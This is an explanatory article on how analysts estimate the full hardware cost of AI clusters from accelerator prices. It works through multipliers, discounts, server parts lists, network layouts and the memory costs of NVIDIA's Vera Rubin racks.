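# How much an AI cluster costs beyond its accelerator chips

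## What counts as the cost of an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a group of computers, connected by a fast network, that work as one machine to train or run AI models. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), with their memory packaged beside them. Accelerators are the largest single cost of a cluster, but the remaining equipment and the building can together cost as much or more. An analyst who knows only how many chips a company owns therefore usually estimates the total hardware price by multiplying the price of the chips by a factor, often 1.5 to 2.

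Analysts work this way because chip counts are much easier to find than prices. Owners often announce how large their clusters are. In July 2026, for example, NVIDIA and the Japanese company Noetra announced a 140-megawatt site with 27,500 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs in 382 racks (James, *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*, 2026). In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled data on about 500 systems but found reported costs for only a limited subset, most of them in the public sector. Even those figures need care, because some are planned contract values and some combine the purchase with several years of operation. Most GPU suppliers do not publish wholesale prices either, so the researchers relied on retailers' prices and experts' reports.

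Where an owner gives no chip count, outsiders can often infer one. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a database of AI data centres, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the steps. Analysts count the cooling units in satellite images and read the permits that owners need for backup generators. From these they estimate how much electrical power the computing equipment can draw, and then they divide:

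$$\text{accelerators} = \frac{\text{power for computing equipment}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{other IT overhead}}$$

The two overheads cover the electricity that goes to processors, switches and other equipment besides the accelerators.

Chip counts can also be misread because the unit is ambiguous. NVIDIA's GB200 is a "superchip" that carries two GPUs, so a rack with 72 GPUs holds 36 GB200s. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources that refer to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. A reader who took them for superchips would double the estimated accelerator cost before applying any multiplier.

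### What the buyer pays for

The examples here are NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs, and its GB200 NVL72, a system with 72 GPUs that fills a whole rack. NVIDIA has published detailed parts lists for both systems, and much of the public work on cluster costs starts from them. Both are older than the Vera Rubin NVL72, racks of which were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle by July 2026, according to *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026).

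In the H100 server the accelerators are eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. NVIDIA's user guide for the machine lists what comes with them:

- two 56-core Intel processors and 2 terabytes of ordinary memory
- ten solid-state drives, two for the operating system and eight for data
- four NVSwitch chips, which join the eight GPUs to one another over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs
- eight network cards for traffic to other servers, and two more for storage and management
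- six power supplies, for a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts

A server's price covers all of this plus the maker's markup. It includes the network cards, but the buyer pays separately for switches and for cables, which NVIDIA does not include with the server.

The GB200 rack contains the same kinds of parts in different proportions. NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide describes 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two NVIDIA Grace CPUs, or one CPU for every two GPUs, compared with one for every four in the H100 server. Nine more trays hold the switches that connect all 72 GPUs over NVLink. The rack also has eight power shelves, a copper bar that distributes the current, and pipes for liquid cooling. It draws about 120 kilowatts, or roughly 1.7 kilowatts per GPU, compared with 1.3 in the H100 server. In an H100 cluster, 72 GPUs would need nine servers and an outside network to connect them, so the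 server price of a GB200 rack includes some of the networking that an H100 buyer pays for separately.

The network between servers is another part of the cost. NVIDIA's *Major Components* list for a cluster of 127 H100 servers, with 1,016 GPUs in total, includes 48 switches and 2,040 high-speed cables, about two per GPU, for the network that carries traffic between GPUs. That network also needs more than 2,000 transceivers, the small modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. Another 16 switches connect the servers to storage, and 16 more handle management. The cluster also needs racks, the power strips inside them and a handful of management servers, none of which is included in the price of a DGX H100.

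Networking costs depend on a cluster's design as well as its size, so two clusters with identical GPUs can have quite different network bills. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a guide for companies that rent out GPUs, ranks networking as the largest cost of a cluster after the servers. According to the guide, optical transceivers are expensive, but a buyer who places the switches close together can replace many of them with cheap copper cable.

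Shared storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model in mid-training. Every server needs access to the same files, so the drives inside the servers can't replace it. In its H100 reference design, *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, NVIDIA specifies two storage systems, a fast one for training and a second for users' files. It leaves the fast one to certified partner firms, so storage tends to be quoted separately. Patel and Nishball write that software licences account for more of the storage cost than the machines do. In the GB200 edition of the same design, NVIDIA notes that existing file servers are often enough for users' files, so some buyers already own part of the storage they need.

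The cost of the building includes land, the shell, construction labour, the grid connection, transformers, backup generators and cooling plant. Epoch AI's guide to its database fields puts everything that is not computing hardware under "construction cost". In practice, power and cooling equipment falls into both categories. The GB200's power shelves and coolant pipes come with the rack, while the electrical gear that feeds the shelves and the chillers that cool the liquid come with the building.

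### Three boundaries, three multipliers

Published cost figures cover one of three scopes. The narrowest is the server alone. The next is cluster hardware, meaning the accelerators, the rest of the servers, the network between them and shared storage. The widest is the whole data centre, which adds the facility.

As a made-up example, suppose a company spends $100 million on accelerators, $50 million on the rest of the servers, $50 million on network and storage, and $56 million on the facility.

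| Boundary | What it adds | Running total | Accelerators' share | Chip-cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Processors, memory, drives, internal links, markup | $150 million | 67% | 1.5 |
| Cluster hardware | Network between servers, shared storage | $200 million | 50% | 2 |
| Whole data centre | Land, building, power equipment, cooling | $256 million | 39% | about 2.6 |

The last two columns hold the same information. The accelerators' share is their cost divided by the total, and the chip-cost multiplier is the total divided by their cost, so each is the reciprocal of the other:

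$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{1}{\text{accelerators' share}}$$

If chips make up 67% of a cluster's cost, the cluster costs 1 ÷ 0.67, or about $1.50, per dollar of chips, so the other items add about 50 cents. They add a dollar if the chips' share is 50%, and about $1.56 if it is 39%.

The multiplier is the reciprocal of the chips' share of the total cost, so an error in the share changes it more when the share is small. If the true share is 62% rather than 67%, the multiplier rises from 1.5 to 1.6. If it is 34% rather than 39%, the multiplier rises from 2.6 to 2.9. On $10 billion of chips, the first error changes the estimated total by about $1.2 billion and the second by nearly $3.8 billion.

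Three analysts could work from the same invoices for this purchase and report that chips are two thirds of the cost, half of it, or well under half, without any of them making a mistake. Their shares differ because they include different items in the total. Most disagreements over published shares begin this way. Analysts also differ over prices and discounts, but comparing their prices is pointless until their totals cover the same items.

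The name of a cost figure is a poor guide to what it includes. Pilz and colleagues use "hardware cost" for accelerators, other server parts and networking, and they leave out the data centre, maintenance and electricity. Epoch AI researchers contributed to that work, but the "total capital cost" in Epoch AI's own database includes the building and the land. Patel and Nishball's "all-in" price per server includes the network but excludes storage. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster's "hardware acquisition cost" as the cost of its chips, servers and networking equipment, which excludes the building and has no separate item for shared storage. Figures that use the middle boundary can therefore differ in whether they include storage.

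A multiplier also has to match the price it is applied to. Analysts often use one factor to get from the cost of the chips to the cost of the servers, and another to get from the servers to the cluster. In the example, the first factor is 1.5 and the second is 200 ÷ 150, or 1.33, which multiply to 2. Someone starting from the $150 million server price should apply only the second factor. Applying the full chip-cost multiplier of 2 would give $300 million, 50% more than the cluster cost, because the server price already includes the processors, memory and markup.

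### Cost over time, and two kinds of power

All the totals so far are acquisition costs, which the owner pays up front for the equipment. Amortised cost is the share of that sum assigned to one period or one training run. If the $200 million of hardware loses its value evenly over four years, a training run that occupies the cluster for three months has an amortised hardware cost of $12.5 million. Cottier and colleagues recommend using amortised cost to study the economics of training a model, and acquisition cost to study how much capital a developer needs to enter the field.

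Total cost of ownership is the cost of buying the equipment plus the cost of running it for as long as the owner keeps it. It includes electricity, maintenance, staff, taxes and water. A share of total cost of ownership cannot be used in the formula above to calculate a hardware multiplier, because its denominator includes years of electricity bills.

Power figures also need a defined scope. IT power is the capacity available to servers, network equipment and storage. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Owners do not report the two consistently, and Pilz and colleagues found that some published figures may cover only IT power while others cover facility power.

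It is unclear whether the 140 megawatts in the Noetra announcement is facility power or IT power. Divided among 382 racks, it provides about 366 kilowatts per rack for computing if it is IT power, but only about 262 if it is facility power and cooling and losses take 40 megawatts. The ambiguity doesn't affect a cost estimate here because the number of GPUs is public. At a site where power is the only clue, an analyst who mistook 140 megawatts of facility power for IT power would overestimate the number of accelerators, and every cost calculated from it, by 40%.

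## Estimating from chip prices: Epoch AI's multipliers

Epoch AI's two factors come from Cottier and colleagues, who in 2024 estimated the cost of training frontier AI models. They had prices for single GPUs and single servers, so they used one factor to convert chip prices to server prices and another to convert server prices to the cost of a whole cluster. In 2025, Pilz and colleagues reused both factors for their dataset of supercomputers and added a third for bulk discounts.

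### From chip to server to cluster

The chip-to-server factor is the price of one of NVIDIA's eight-GPU DGX servers divided by the price of eight GPUs on their own:

$$\text{chip-to-server factor} = \frac{\text{price of a DGX server}}{8 \times \text{price of one GPU}}$$

Cottier and colleagues found prices, from around the time of release, for three GPUs and the servers containing them. The factor, which is the server price divided by the total price of its GPUs, was 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100. They used the mean, 1.64, for every other NVIDIA chip and for Google's TPUs. They list the A100 at $15,000 in 2020, so eight cost $120,000. A factor of 1.66 implies a server price of about $199,000, of which about $79,000 is for parts other than the GPUs.

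For the network between servers they relied on a then unpublished estimate by a researcher named Kostovic, who had priced NVIDIA's reference design for an H100 cluster, the SuperPOD. The network made up about 19% of the total. That leaves 81% for the servers, so the server-to-cluster factor is

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.19} = \frac{1}{0.81} \approx 1.23$$

The 19% is a share of the finished cluster's cost, so multiplying the server bill by 1.19 underestimates that cost by nearly 4%.

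Multiplied together, the two factors give about 2.02, so a cluster costs roughly twice as much as its chips. For 10,000 GPUs at $15,000 each, the estimate runs as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 10,000 × $15,000 | $150 million |
| Servers | × 1.64 | $246 million |
| Cluster hardware at list price | ÷ 0.81 | about $304 million |
| Cluster hardware with a 15% discount | × 0.85 | about $258 million |

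When Cottier and colleagues had a server price instead of a chip price, they divided it by the number of GPUs in the server and applied only the 1.23 multiplier. This per-GPU price is easy to mistake for a chip price. For example, *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running a language model on very cheap old GPUs, gives $75,000 "per GPU" for NVIDIA's B200, which is a $600,000 quotation for a full system divided by eight. That figure already includes the other server components and some networking hardware. Multiplying it by 1.23 gives about $92,000 per GPU for the cluster hardware. Multiplying it by 2.02 gives about $152,000, which counts the rest of the server twice.

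### The bulk discount

Pilz and colleagues added the last line of the table, a 15% discount on the whole hardware bill, because large buyers negotiate. The discount lowers the multiplier from 2.02 to about 1.72.

The lower multiplier, 1.72, is the price paid for the cluster divided by the *list* price of the chips. The discount also reduces the chip bill, from $150 million to $127.5 million, so the chips account for 49% of the $258 million cost, not the 58% that the reciprocal of 1.72 would suggest. An analyst who knows what the buyer paid per chip should therefore multiply by 2.02, because multiplying a negotiated price by 1.72 would count the discount twice.

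There is little evidence for the 15% discount, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it partly because it brought their estimates closest to the costs owners reported, but those reports come mostly from the public sector, where discounts are often larger. They also cite analysts at Citi, who implied that Microsoft paid 33% less than other buyers. If Microsoft and the others bought equal quantities, the average discount would be about 16%. Oak Ridge National Laboratory seems to have got a much larger discount, close to 50%, on the GPUs for its Summit supercomputer.

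Differences in discounts affect the estimate more than the second decimal place of the factors does. With 33% off the whole bill, the multiplier on list price falls to about 1.36. With 50% off, it is almost exactly 1, so the buyer gets the entire cluster for about what the chips alone would cost at list price. Pilz and colleagues expect their flat rate to overestimate costs for national laboratories and the largest GPU buyers, and to underestimate them elsewhere.

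### One set of factors, three sets of shares

In the example, chips account for $150 million of the $304 million, or 49%. The other server parts account for $96 million (32%) and the network for $58 million (19%). These percentages don't appear in the paper's headline results because Cottier and colleagues report shares of larger totals.

| Share of | Chips | Other server parts | Network | Energy | Research staff |
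|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster hardware | 49% | 32% | 19% | – | – |
| Hardware and energy for a training run | 44% | 29% | 17% | 9% | – |
| Whole development of a model | about 23–32% | 15–22% | 9–13% | 2–6% | 29–49% |

The second row is the average split across the frontier models in the study, including the electricity used in training. Without electricity, the three hardware items sum to 90%, so the 44% item becomes 44 ÷ 90, or 49%. Dividing the other two items by 90% likewise recovers 32% and 19%. Spreading the purchase price over time doesn't change these shares, because the method depreciates every part of the cluster at the same rate.

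The third row covers GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Its total includes researchers' pay and equity, and hardware of all kinds makes up only 47–64% of it. The figure for chips is 49% of that range. The same calculation for the other server parts and the network gives results within two percentage points of the ranges in the paper's abstract.

So a reader who treats 44% as the chips' share of the cluster's cost, and divides 1 by it, gets a multiplier of 2.27 and a cluster cost of $341 million, which is 12% too high. Doing the same with the shares in the bottom row gives a multiplier between 3 and 4.3, and most of the excess is salaries.

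### How good are the inputs?

The chip-to-server factor is based on three GPUs, the newest from 2020. Cottier and colleagues used prices for DGX machines, NVIDIA's own finished servers. They note that NVIDIA's HGX line suits large custom clusters better, but they found very little information on HGX prices. They also had to assume that the DGX price covers all the links between the GPUs.

The factor also depends on the date of each price. By 2022, an A100 sold for $12,500, according to the same paper. If the server had still cost $199,000, the factor would have been 1.99 instead of 1.66. Combining an old server price with a new GPU price, or the reverse, can therefore distort the factor substantially.

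The only check against a newer machine is Patel and Wong's 2023 parts list for the DGX H100, which implies a factor of about 1.4. Cottier and colleagues got this by dividing the total cost by the cost of the board that carries the eight GPUs. That board also holds four NVSwitch chips, so the ratio to the GPUs alone must be a little higher. GPU prices have risen faster than the prices of the processors and memory around them, but this doesn't readily explain the lower figure, because the factor rose between the P100, which the paper prices at $5,699, and the A100, at $15,000. Three data points and a parts list are too little to establish whether there is a trend. Cottier and colleagues gave the factor a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.1, deliberately wider than the range in their data.

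The network factor rests on less evidence, though the estimates roughly agree. In Kostovic's estimate, the network's share of the cost rises from 19% to 20% for clusters of 4,096 GPUs or more, which need a third layer of switches. At 20%, the 10,000-GPU example should cost about $308 million. Another hardware expert told Cottier and colleagues that the network accounts for 10% to 20% of the cost of A100 clusters that use InfiniBand, a type of high-speed network, which gives a factor between 1.11 and 1.25. A more recent cost model, in *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), adds 18% to the cost of a $285,000 eight-GPU server for networking and storage together, a factor of 1.18. This is lower than Epoch AI's factor even though it includes storage, but the 18% is a stated assumption, not an observed price.

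*Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) uses catalogue prices in its cost model. These may overstate or understate the network's share of the total, so the paper multiplies the network cost by an adjustable factor to test how the results change. In the example cluster, halving the $58 million network cost lowers the total to $275 million and doubling it raises the total to $361 million, so the multiplier ranges from about 1.8 to 2.4.

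Pilz and colleagues apply factors of 1.64 and 1.23 to every system, including those with P100s or A100s, for which Cottier and colleagues had separate factors. They think it unlikely that all systems have the same overheads, especially those built five years earlier. The three GPUs used to derive 1.64 did not come in rack-scale machines such as the GB200 NVL72, whose price includes network equipment that used to sit outside the server. The first factor should therefore be higher for these machines and the second lower.

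#### Chips without a price

Google had never sold its TPUs when the two papers appeared, so there was no chip price to multiply. Cottier and colleagues derived a price from a low and a high estimate. The low estimate starts from the cost of manufacturing an H100 system, adjusts it for the TPU's relative performance and release date, and divides by 1.64 to convert the server cost to a chip cost. The high estimate is what NVIDIA would have charged for a GPU of equal performance. For the TPU v4, the two estimates are $2,203 and $12,119, and their geometric mean is about $5,200.

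The two estimates for TPUs differ by a factor of more than five, so the choice between multipliers hardly matters for them. The chip-to-server factor cancels out in the low estimate, because the method divides by it to get from server to chip and then multiplies by it to get back. Better price data may emerge. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports $800 billion in contracts for TPUs and GPUs.

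### Where "1.5 to 2" comes from

Most of the usual range follows from two choices, the chip-to-server factor and whether to assume a discount:

| Chip-to-server factor | Multiplier at list price | Multiplier with 15% off |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (DGX H100 parts list) | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| 1.64 (mean of three older GPUs) | 2.02 | 1.72 |

All four multipliers use the same network factor. Two are nearly equal, at about 1.7, but one applies to an H100 buyer who pays list price for a server with modest overheads, and the other to a bulk buyer of a server with larger overheads. If a 1.7 is quoted without explanation, it is worth checking which one it is, because only the second already includes a discount.

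The table's estimates for the example cluster range from $220 million to $304 million, but the stated error bands are much wider. Cottier and colleagues put the true acquisition cost of a GPU cluster between half and twice their estimate with 90% confidence, or about $152 million to $608 million here. For TPU clusters, the range is from one-fifth to four times the estimate. Pilz and colleagues allow a factor of about 3 either way, which would put the discounted cluster between roughly $80 million and $800 million.

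Most of that uncertainty comes from the price of the chip. Cottier and colleagues consider their GPU prices accurate only to within a factor of 2, whereas the interval for the chip-to-server factor runs from about 20% below the central value to 30% above it. Cottier and colleagues used the earliest known price for each GPU, while Pilz and colleagues used the latest one from before the cluster began operating. For a cluster of 10,000 A100s that opened at the end of 2022, the first method gives $15,000 per chip and the second gives $12,500, which lowers the list-price total from $304 million to $253 million.

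Epoch AI's database of supercomputers shows the same problem with newer chips. It lists a calculated hardware cost of $6.6 billion for a planned Oracle cluster of 131,072 B200s, or about $50,000 per GPU. Undoing the three factors gives a list price of about $29,000 per GPU and $384,000 per eight-GPU server, compared with the $600,000 quotation in *DumpsterCluster*. One retailer's quotation is weak evidence of what Oracle would pay, but it is 56% above the calculated server price, a much larger gap than the 17% between 1.4 and 1.64.

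Reported costs are not always a reliable check on estimates, because sources can disagree. For Frontier, a government supercomputer at Oak Ridge, Epoch AI's database page lists a reported cost of $200 million, while the paper by Pilz and colleagues gives $600 million.

### From the cluster to a training run

Cottier and colleagues built the multipliers to find out what a training run costs, and for that they needed the amortised cost. They assume that hardware loses value as newer GPUs offer more performance per dollar, at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. The hardware cost of a run is the value that the cluster loses while the run lasts, which they approximate as

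$$\text{amortised cost} \approx \text{start value per chip} \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8{,}760} \times 0.14 \ln 10$$

Chip-hours are the number of chips times the hours each one runs. A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.14 ln 10 is about 0.32. The "start value" is the full acquisition cost per chip, including its share of the server and network, minus any depreciation before the run begins.

Suppose the example cluster is new, its owner paid list price, and a training run uses all 10,000 chips for 90 days. The start value is about $30,400 per chip. The run takes 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours, or 2,466 chip-years. Multiplying $30,400 by 2,466 and by 0.32 gives a training cost of about $24 million. Counting only the $15,000 chips would give $12 million, because the estimated training cost is proportional to the start value.

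The cost also depends on when the run starts. The same run would cost about $17.5 million if it started a year after the purchase. Spreading the price evenly over four years, as accountants often do, would give about $19 million for any 90 days in that period. The exact depreciation rate has less influence. When Cottier and colleagues varied it from 0.10 to 0.18, their estimates changed by between −15% and +10% on average.

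Epoch AI estimates that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire. If its average cost shares hold for GPT-4, roughly $400 million of that went on things other than accelerators. It estimates that the final training run cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy. Including experiments and other development work raises the amortised hardware cost to an estimated $90 million.

Very few developers have published both the computing they used and what it cost them, so there is little data to test the method against. Meta's log for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, a total of $1.98 million, but the method gives $0.7 million including energy. For BLOOM, another large open model, the project's grant and energy records suggest that the final run cost about $1.2 million, while the method gives $0.8 million to $0.9 million. Both estimates are low, although the hourly rate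 in Meta's log was approximate.

Chip-hours are often the least certain input. When a developer doesn't disclose them, an analyst must estimate the training run's total operations and divide by the speed that each chip sustains. If each chip ran at 150 trillion operations per second, as BLOOM's A100s did, the 90-day example would amount to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Cottier and colleagues consider their chip-hours accurate to within a factor of 3, a larger error than any plausible choice of multiplier would cause.

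Recent evidence suggests that outsiders' estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of two. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In response, Vladimir Nesov lowered a guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models from 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000, in a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). For a run of fixed length, that halves the estimated hardware cost, as would leaving out the servers and the network.

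## Estimating from server prices and parts lists

An analyst who knows the price of a whole server can start from that and skip the chip-to-server factor. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the prices that a typical "hyperscaler", one of the largest cloud companies, pays for two NVIDIA systems.

| | H100 server (8 GPUs) | GB200 NVL72 rack (72 GPUs) |
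|---|---|---|
| Server price | $190,000 | $3.1 million |
| All-in price | $250,000 | $3.9 million |
| All-in price ÷ server price | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| Server price per GPU | about $24,000 | about $43,000 |
| All-in price per GPU | about $31,000 | about $54,000 |

A cluster's cost is the number of servers multiplied by the all-in price per server. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers, for a total of $312.5 million. An analyst who has only the server price can multiply it by Epoch AI's factor of 1.23, which gives $292 million for the same cluster.

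Epoch AI's factor of 1.23 adds only the cost of the network, while the extra $60,000 per H100 server covers storage, networking and other items, and Patel and Nishball do not give separate costs for these. If the factor were right for this server, the network would account for about $44,000 of the $60,000, leaving $16,000 for everything else. The SemiAnalysis prices are therefore compatible with Epoch AI's factor but not enough to confirm it.

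The ratio is lower for the GB200, as expected, because the rack's price already includes the links among its 72 GPUs. But the difference is too small to be reliable, because the prices are round numbers. For example, a rack that cost $3.05 million, and $3.95 million all-in, would have a ratio of 1.30. The extras cost more per GPU in a GB200 cluster, about $11,100 compared with $7,500, but the ratio is lower because the server price per GPU rose by a larger percentage.

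### What moves the network's share

The 2024 guide by Patel and Nishball shows how much a buyer's choices can change the cost of a cluster. Its prices are old, but it includes a complete worked example for 1,024 H100s in 128 servers, a common size for a small cloud company.

Patel and Nishball cut the cost of the server itself from $270,000 to $256,400 by using a mid-range processor, 1 terabyte of ordinary memory instead of 2, and plain network cards in place of two expensive ones with their own processors. This saves $1.74 million across the cluster.

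The servers then need three networks:

- The front-end network connects them to storage and the internet. The guide recommends 200 gigabits per second for each server, half of what suppliers usually quote, and generic switches.
- The back-end network carries traffic between GPUs. It provides 400 gigabits per second for each GPU, or 3,200 per server.
- The management network monitors temperatures and reinstalls operating systems. It needs so little speed that any brand of switch will do.

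The hardest choices are in the back-end network. In NVIDIA's standard design, the first GPU in each of 32 servers connects to one switch, the second GPU in each to another, and so on. The eight streams of data leaving a server therefore go to eight different switches and don't compete. These first-level switches are called leaves, and a second level, the spine, connects them. Both levels are in their own racks, so every link needs optical transceivers.

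A cheaper "top-of-rack" layout puts a leaf switch in the same rack as the servers. The distance is under three metres, so copper cable can replace at least half of the optical links. This saves 34.8% of the back-end network's cost. However, all eight streams from a server enter one switch and share the same links to the spine. In Patel and Nishball's simulation, the congestion reduced bandwidth and made it much less steady.

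Another option keeps the standard connections but places the spine racks between the leaf racks, so that copper can link the switches. This saves 24.9%. The guide's recommendation also cuts the number of spine switches from 16 to 8 and saves 31.6%. This reduces bandwidth between groups of 256 GPUs, but most training traffic stays inside a group.

Together, the changes lower the bill from about $318,000 to $283,000 per server, or from $40.7 million to $36.2 million for the cluster. Costs outside the servers fall from $48,000 to $26,600 per server, which lowers the server-to-cluster factor from 1.18 to 1.10. The 1.18 factor is for the same kind of NVIDIA reference design that Kostovic priced, but it is still below Epoch AI's 1.23.

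The network layout changes the total by a much smaller percentage than it changes the network's own cost. Even if the back-end network accounted for all $48,000 of the extras, a 34.8% saving on it would take only about 5% off the $318,000 total. A change in the server price can affect the factor as much. The same $48,000 adds 18% to the price of a $270,000 server but 25% to that of a $190,000 one, so the factor rises from 1.18 to 1.25.

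Neither total includes shared storage. For 1,024 GPUs, the guide suggests starting with 2 petabytes on eight storage servers, the fewest that most storage software companies recommend. A cluster a quarter of the size would still need eight servers, so storage probably makes up a larger share of a small cluster's cost.

Quotations may also include software. NVIDIA's cluster management package has a list price of $4,500 per GPU per year, or $36,000 a year for an eight-GPU server. That is a recurring charge equal to three quarters of the $48,000, so an analyst should remove it before calculating a hardware factor.

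Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, surveyed GPU cloud companies and found that a small one may pay twice what a hyperscaler pays for the same NVIDIA switch. For comparable clusters of rack-scale servers, they estimate that the smaller company pays 94% more for the network and 10% more in total. If the higher network cost accounts for the whole difference, the network makes up 0.10 ÷ 0.94, or about 11%, of the hyperscaler's bill. For the smaller company, the share is about 19%, the same as in Epoch AI's method.

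### Why large clusters need more switches per GPU

Network costs rise in steps as a cluster grows. A switch has a fixed number of ports. If every GPU is to have full bandwidth, each leaf must use half its ports for GPUs and half for links to the layer above. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, give the largest number of GPUs that L layers of switches with k ports can connect:

$$\text{maximum GPUs} = 2\left(\frac{k}{2}\right)^{L}$$

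The 1,024-GPU cluster uses switches with 64 ports. Two layers of these switches can connect up to 2,048 GPUs (2 × 32²). A larger cluster needs a third layer, which raises the limit to 65,536.

The third layer raises the network cost per GPU. Each GPU needs three cables and five switch ports along its path to the top layer, up from two cables and three ports with two layers. If the network's total cost rose by half, as the number of cables does, its share of the cluster's cost would go from 19% to about 26%. Kostovic's estimate rose only to 20%, which looks low by this count.

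Owners can cut the cost by installing fewer switches in the upper layers. Meta did so in a cluster of 24,000 H100s, where the links between groups of GPUs have a seventh of the bandwidth of those within a group. Owners can also split each GPU's connection between two parallel networks. One of NVIDIA's switches for the Rubin generation has 72 ports at full speed or 144 at half speed. Three layers of these switches can connect 93,312 GPUs with one full-speed link each, or 746,496 with two half-speed links each.

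### A check from NVIDIA's revenue

NVIDIA sells both GPUs and network equipment, so its accounts provide a rough check on the network's share. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* reports data-centre revenue of $51.21 billion in the quarter to October 2025, with $43.03 billion from computing and $8.19 billion (16%) from networking. Total revenue divided by computing revenue is 1.19, not far from Epoch AI's 1.23.

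The agreement is partly luck. Eberly notes in *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand* that NVIDIA's networking revenue includes NVLink. The NVLink equipment inside a rack belongs to the server price, so counting it as networking makes the network's share look too large. NVIDIA's accounts also leave out the parts and markup that server makers add to its boards, which has the same effect. But many buyers also get switches and cables from other companies, and leaving those out makes the network's share look too small.

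Networking's share also changes quickly. Computing revenue had grown by 56% over the year and networking revenue by 162%, so networking's share a year earlier was only about 10%. Eberly attributes networking's growth partly to demand for NVLink, so some of the increase reflects the move to rack-scale servers rather than a more expensive network between them.

Figures for the quarter to October 2026 are less useful because they don't show how much buyers spent on networks. NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue, which secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) divides by customer into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other buyers.

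### Memory prices and the Vera Rubin rack

In 2026 the largest change was in the cost of memory inside the server. Memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, according to Nishball and colleagues, and NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin racks contain far more memory than their predecessors.

The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated the price of one of these racks, the VR200 NVL72, item by item. It called the list a bill of materials, but PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* explains that the figures are what cloud companies pay, not what the parts cost NVIDIA.

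| Item | Estimated price | Share of rack |
|---|---|---|
| 72 Rubin GPUs at $55,000 | $3.96 million | 51% |
| Memory | $2.00 million | 26% |
| 36 Vera processors at $5,000 | $0.18 million | 2% |
| Everything else | $1.66 million | 21% |
| Total | $7.80 million | 100% |

The rack costs 1.97 times as much as its GPUs, not including any network between racks. Epoch AI's chip-to-server factor of 1.64 would give a rack price of only $6.5 million.

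The same factor works well for the previous rack, the GB300 NVL72. In *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, Mujtaba reports Morgan Stanley's figures of about $2.5 million for that rack's GPUs and $373,939 for its memory. The whole rack cost about $4 million, or 1.6 times the GPU price. If the Rubin rack's memory had also cost $373,939, that rack would cost about $6.2 million, or 1.56 times the price of its GPUs, so memory accounts for the entire rise in the ratio.

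Part of the extra cost is for more memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* puts the memory attached to the rack's main processors at 54 terabytes, compared with 17 in a GB200 rack. It also includes about $1 million of flash storage, while the GB200 rack had almost none.

Buyers should check whether a quoted rack price includes all of this. In earlier racks NVIDIA soldered the processors' memory to the board, but in Rubin racks it comes as removable modules, which NVIDIA can price separately. A quote without those modules could be about a million dollars lower.

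#### Does the GPU price include its memory?

Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which counts as part of the accelerator. The accelerators' share of the rack's cost therefore depends on whether Morgan Stanley included the HBM in the $55,000 or in the $2 million memory item.

Press reports differ on whether the memory item includes HBM. Mujtaba writes that it combines HBM with the processors' memory. Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, considers it unlikely to include HBM and describes it as the cost of memory outside the GPU.

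Zafar's reading is more likely to be right. NVIDIA sells the GPU with its HBM already attached, so the GPU's selling price should include the HBM. The other memory could also account for the $2 million without any HBM. Nishball and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA paid about $8 per gigabyte for the processors' memory in early 2026, and they consider a 60% gross margin reasonable. At that margin, the memory would sell for $20 per gigabyte, or about $1.1 million for 54 terabytes. Adding $1 million of flash brings the total to roughly $2.1 million.

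An estimate by another firm, Bernstein, is some evidence, however, that Morgan Stanley counted HBM under memory. Bernstein's estimate is the $9.1 million in Zafar's title, and it puts memory and storage together at about $3.2 million. Bernstein attributes the gap between the two rack prices to HBM, which it expects to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027. With HBM at $16.60 per gigabyte, it gets a total close to Morgan Stanley's. If the higher HBM price moves the memory item from $2 million to $3.2 million, Bernstein must be counting HBM there.

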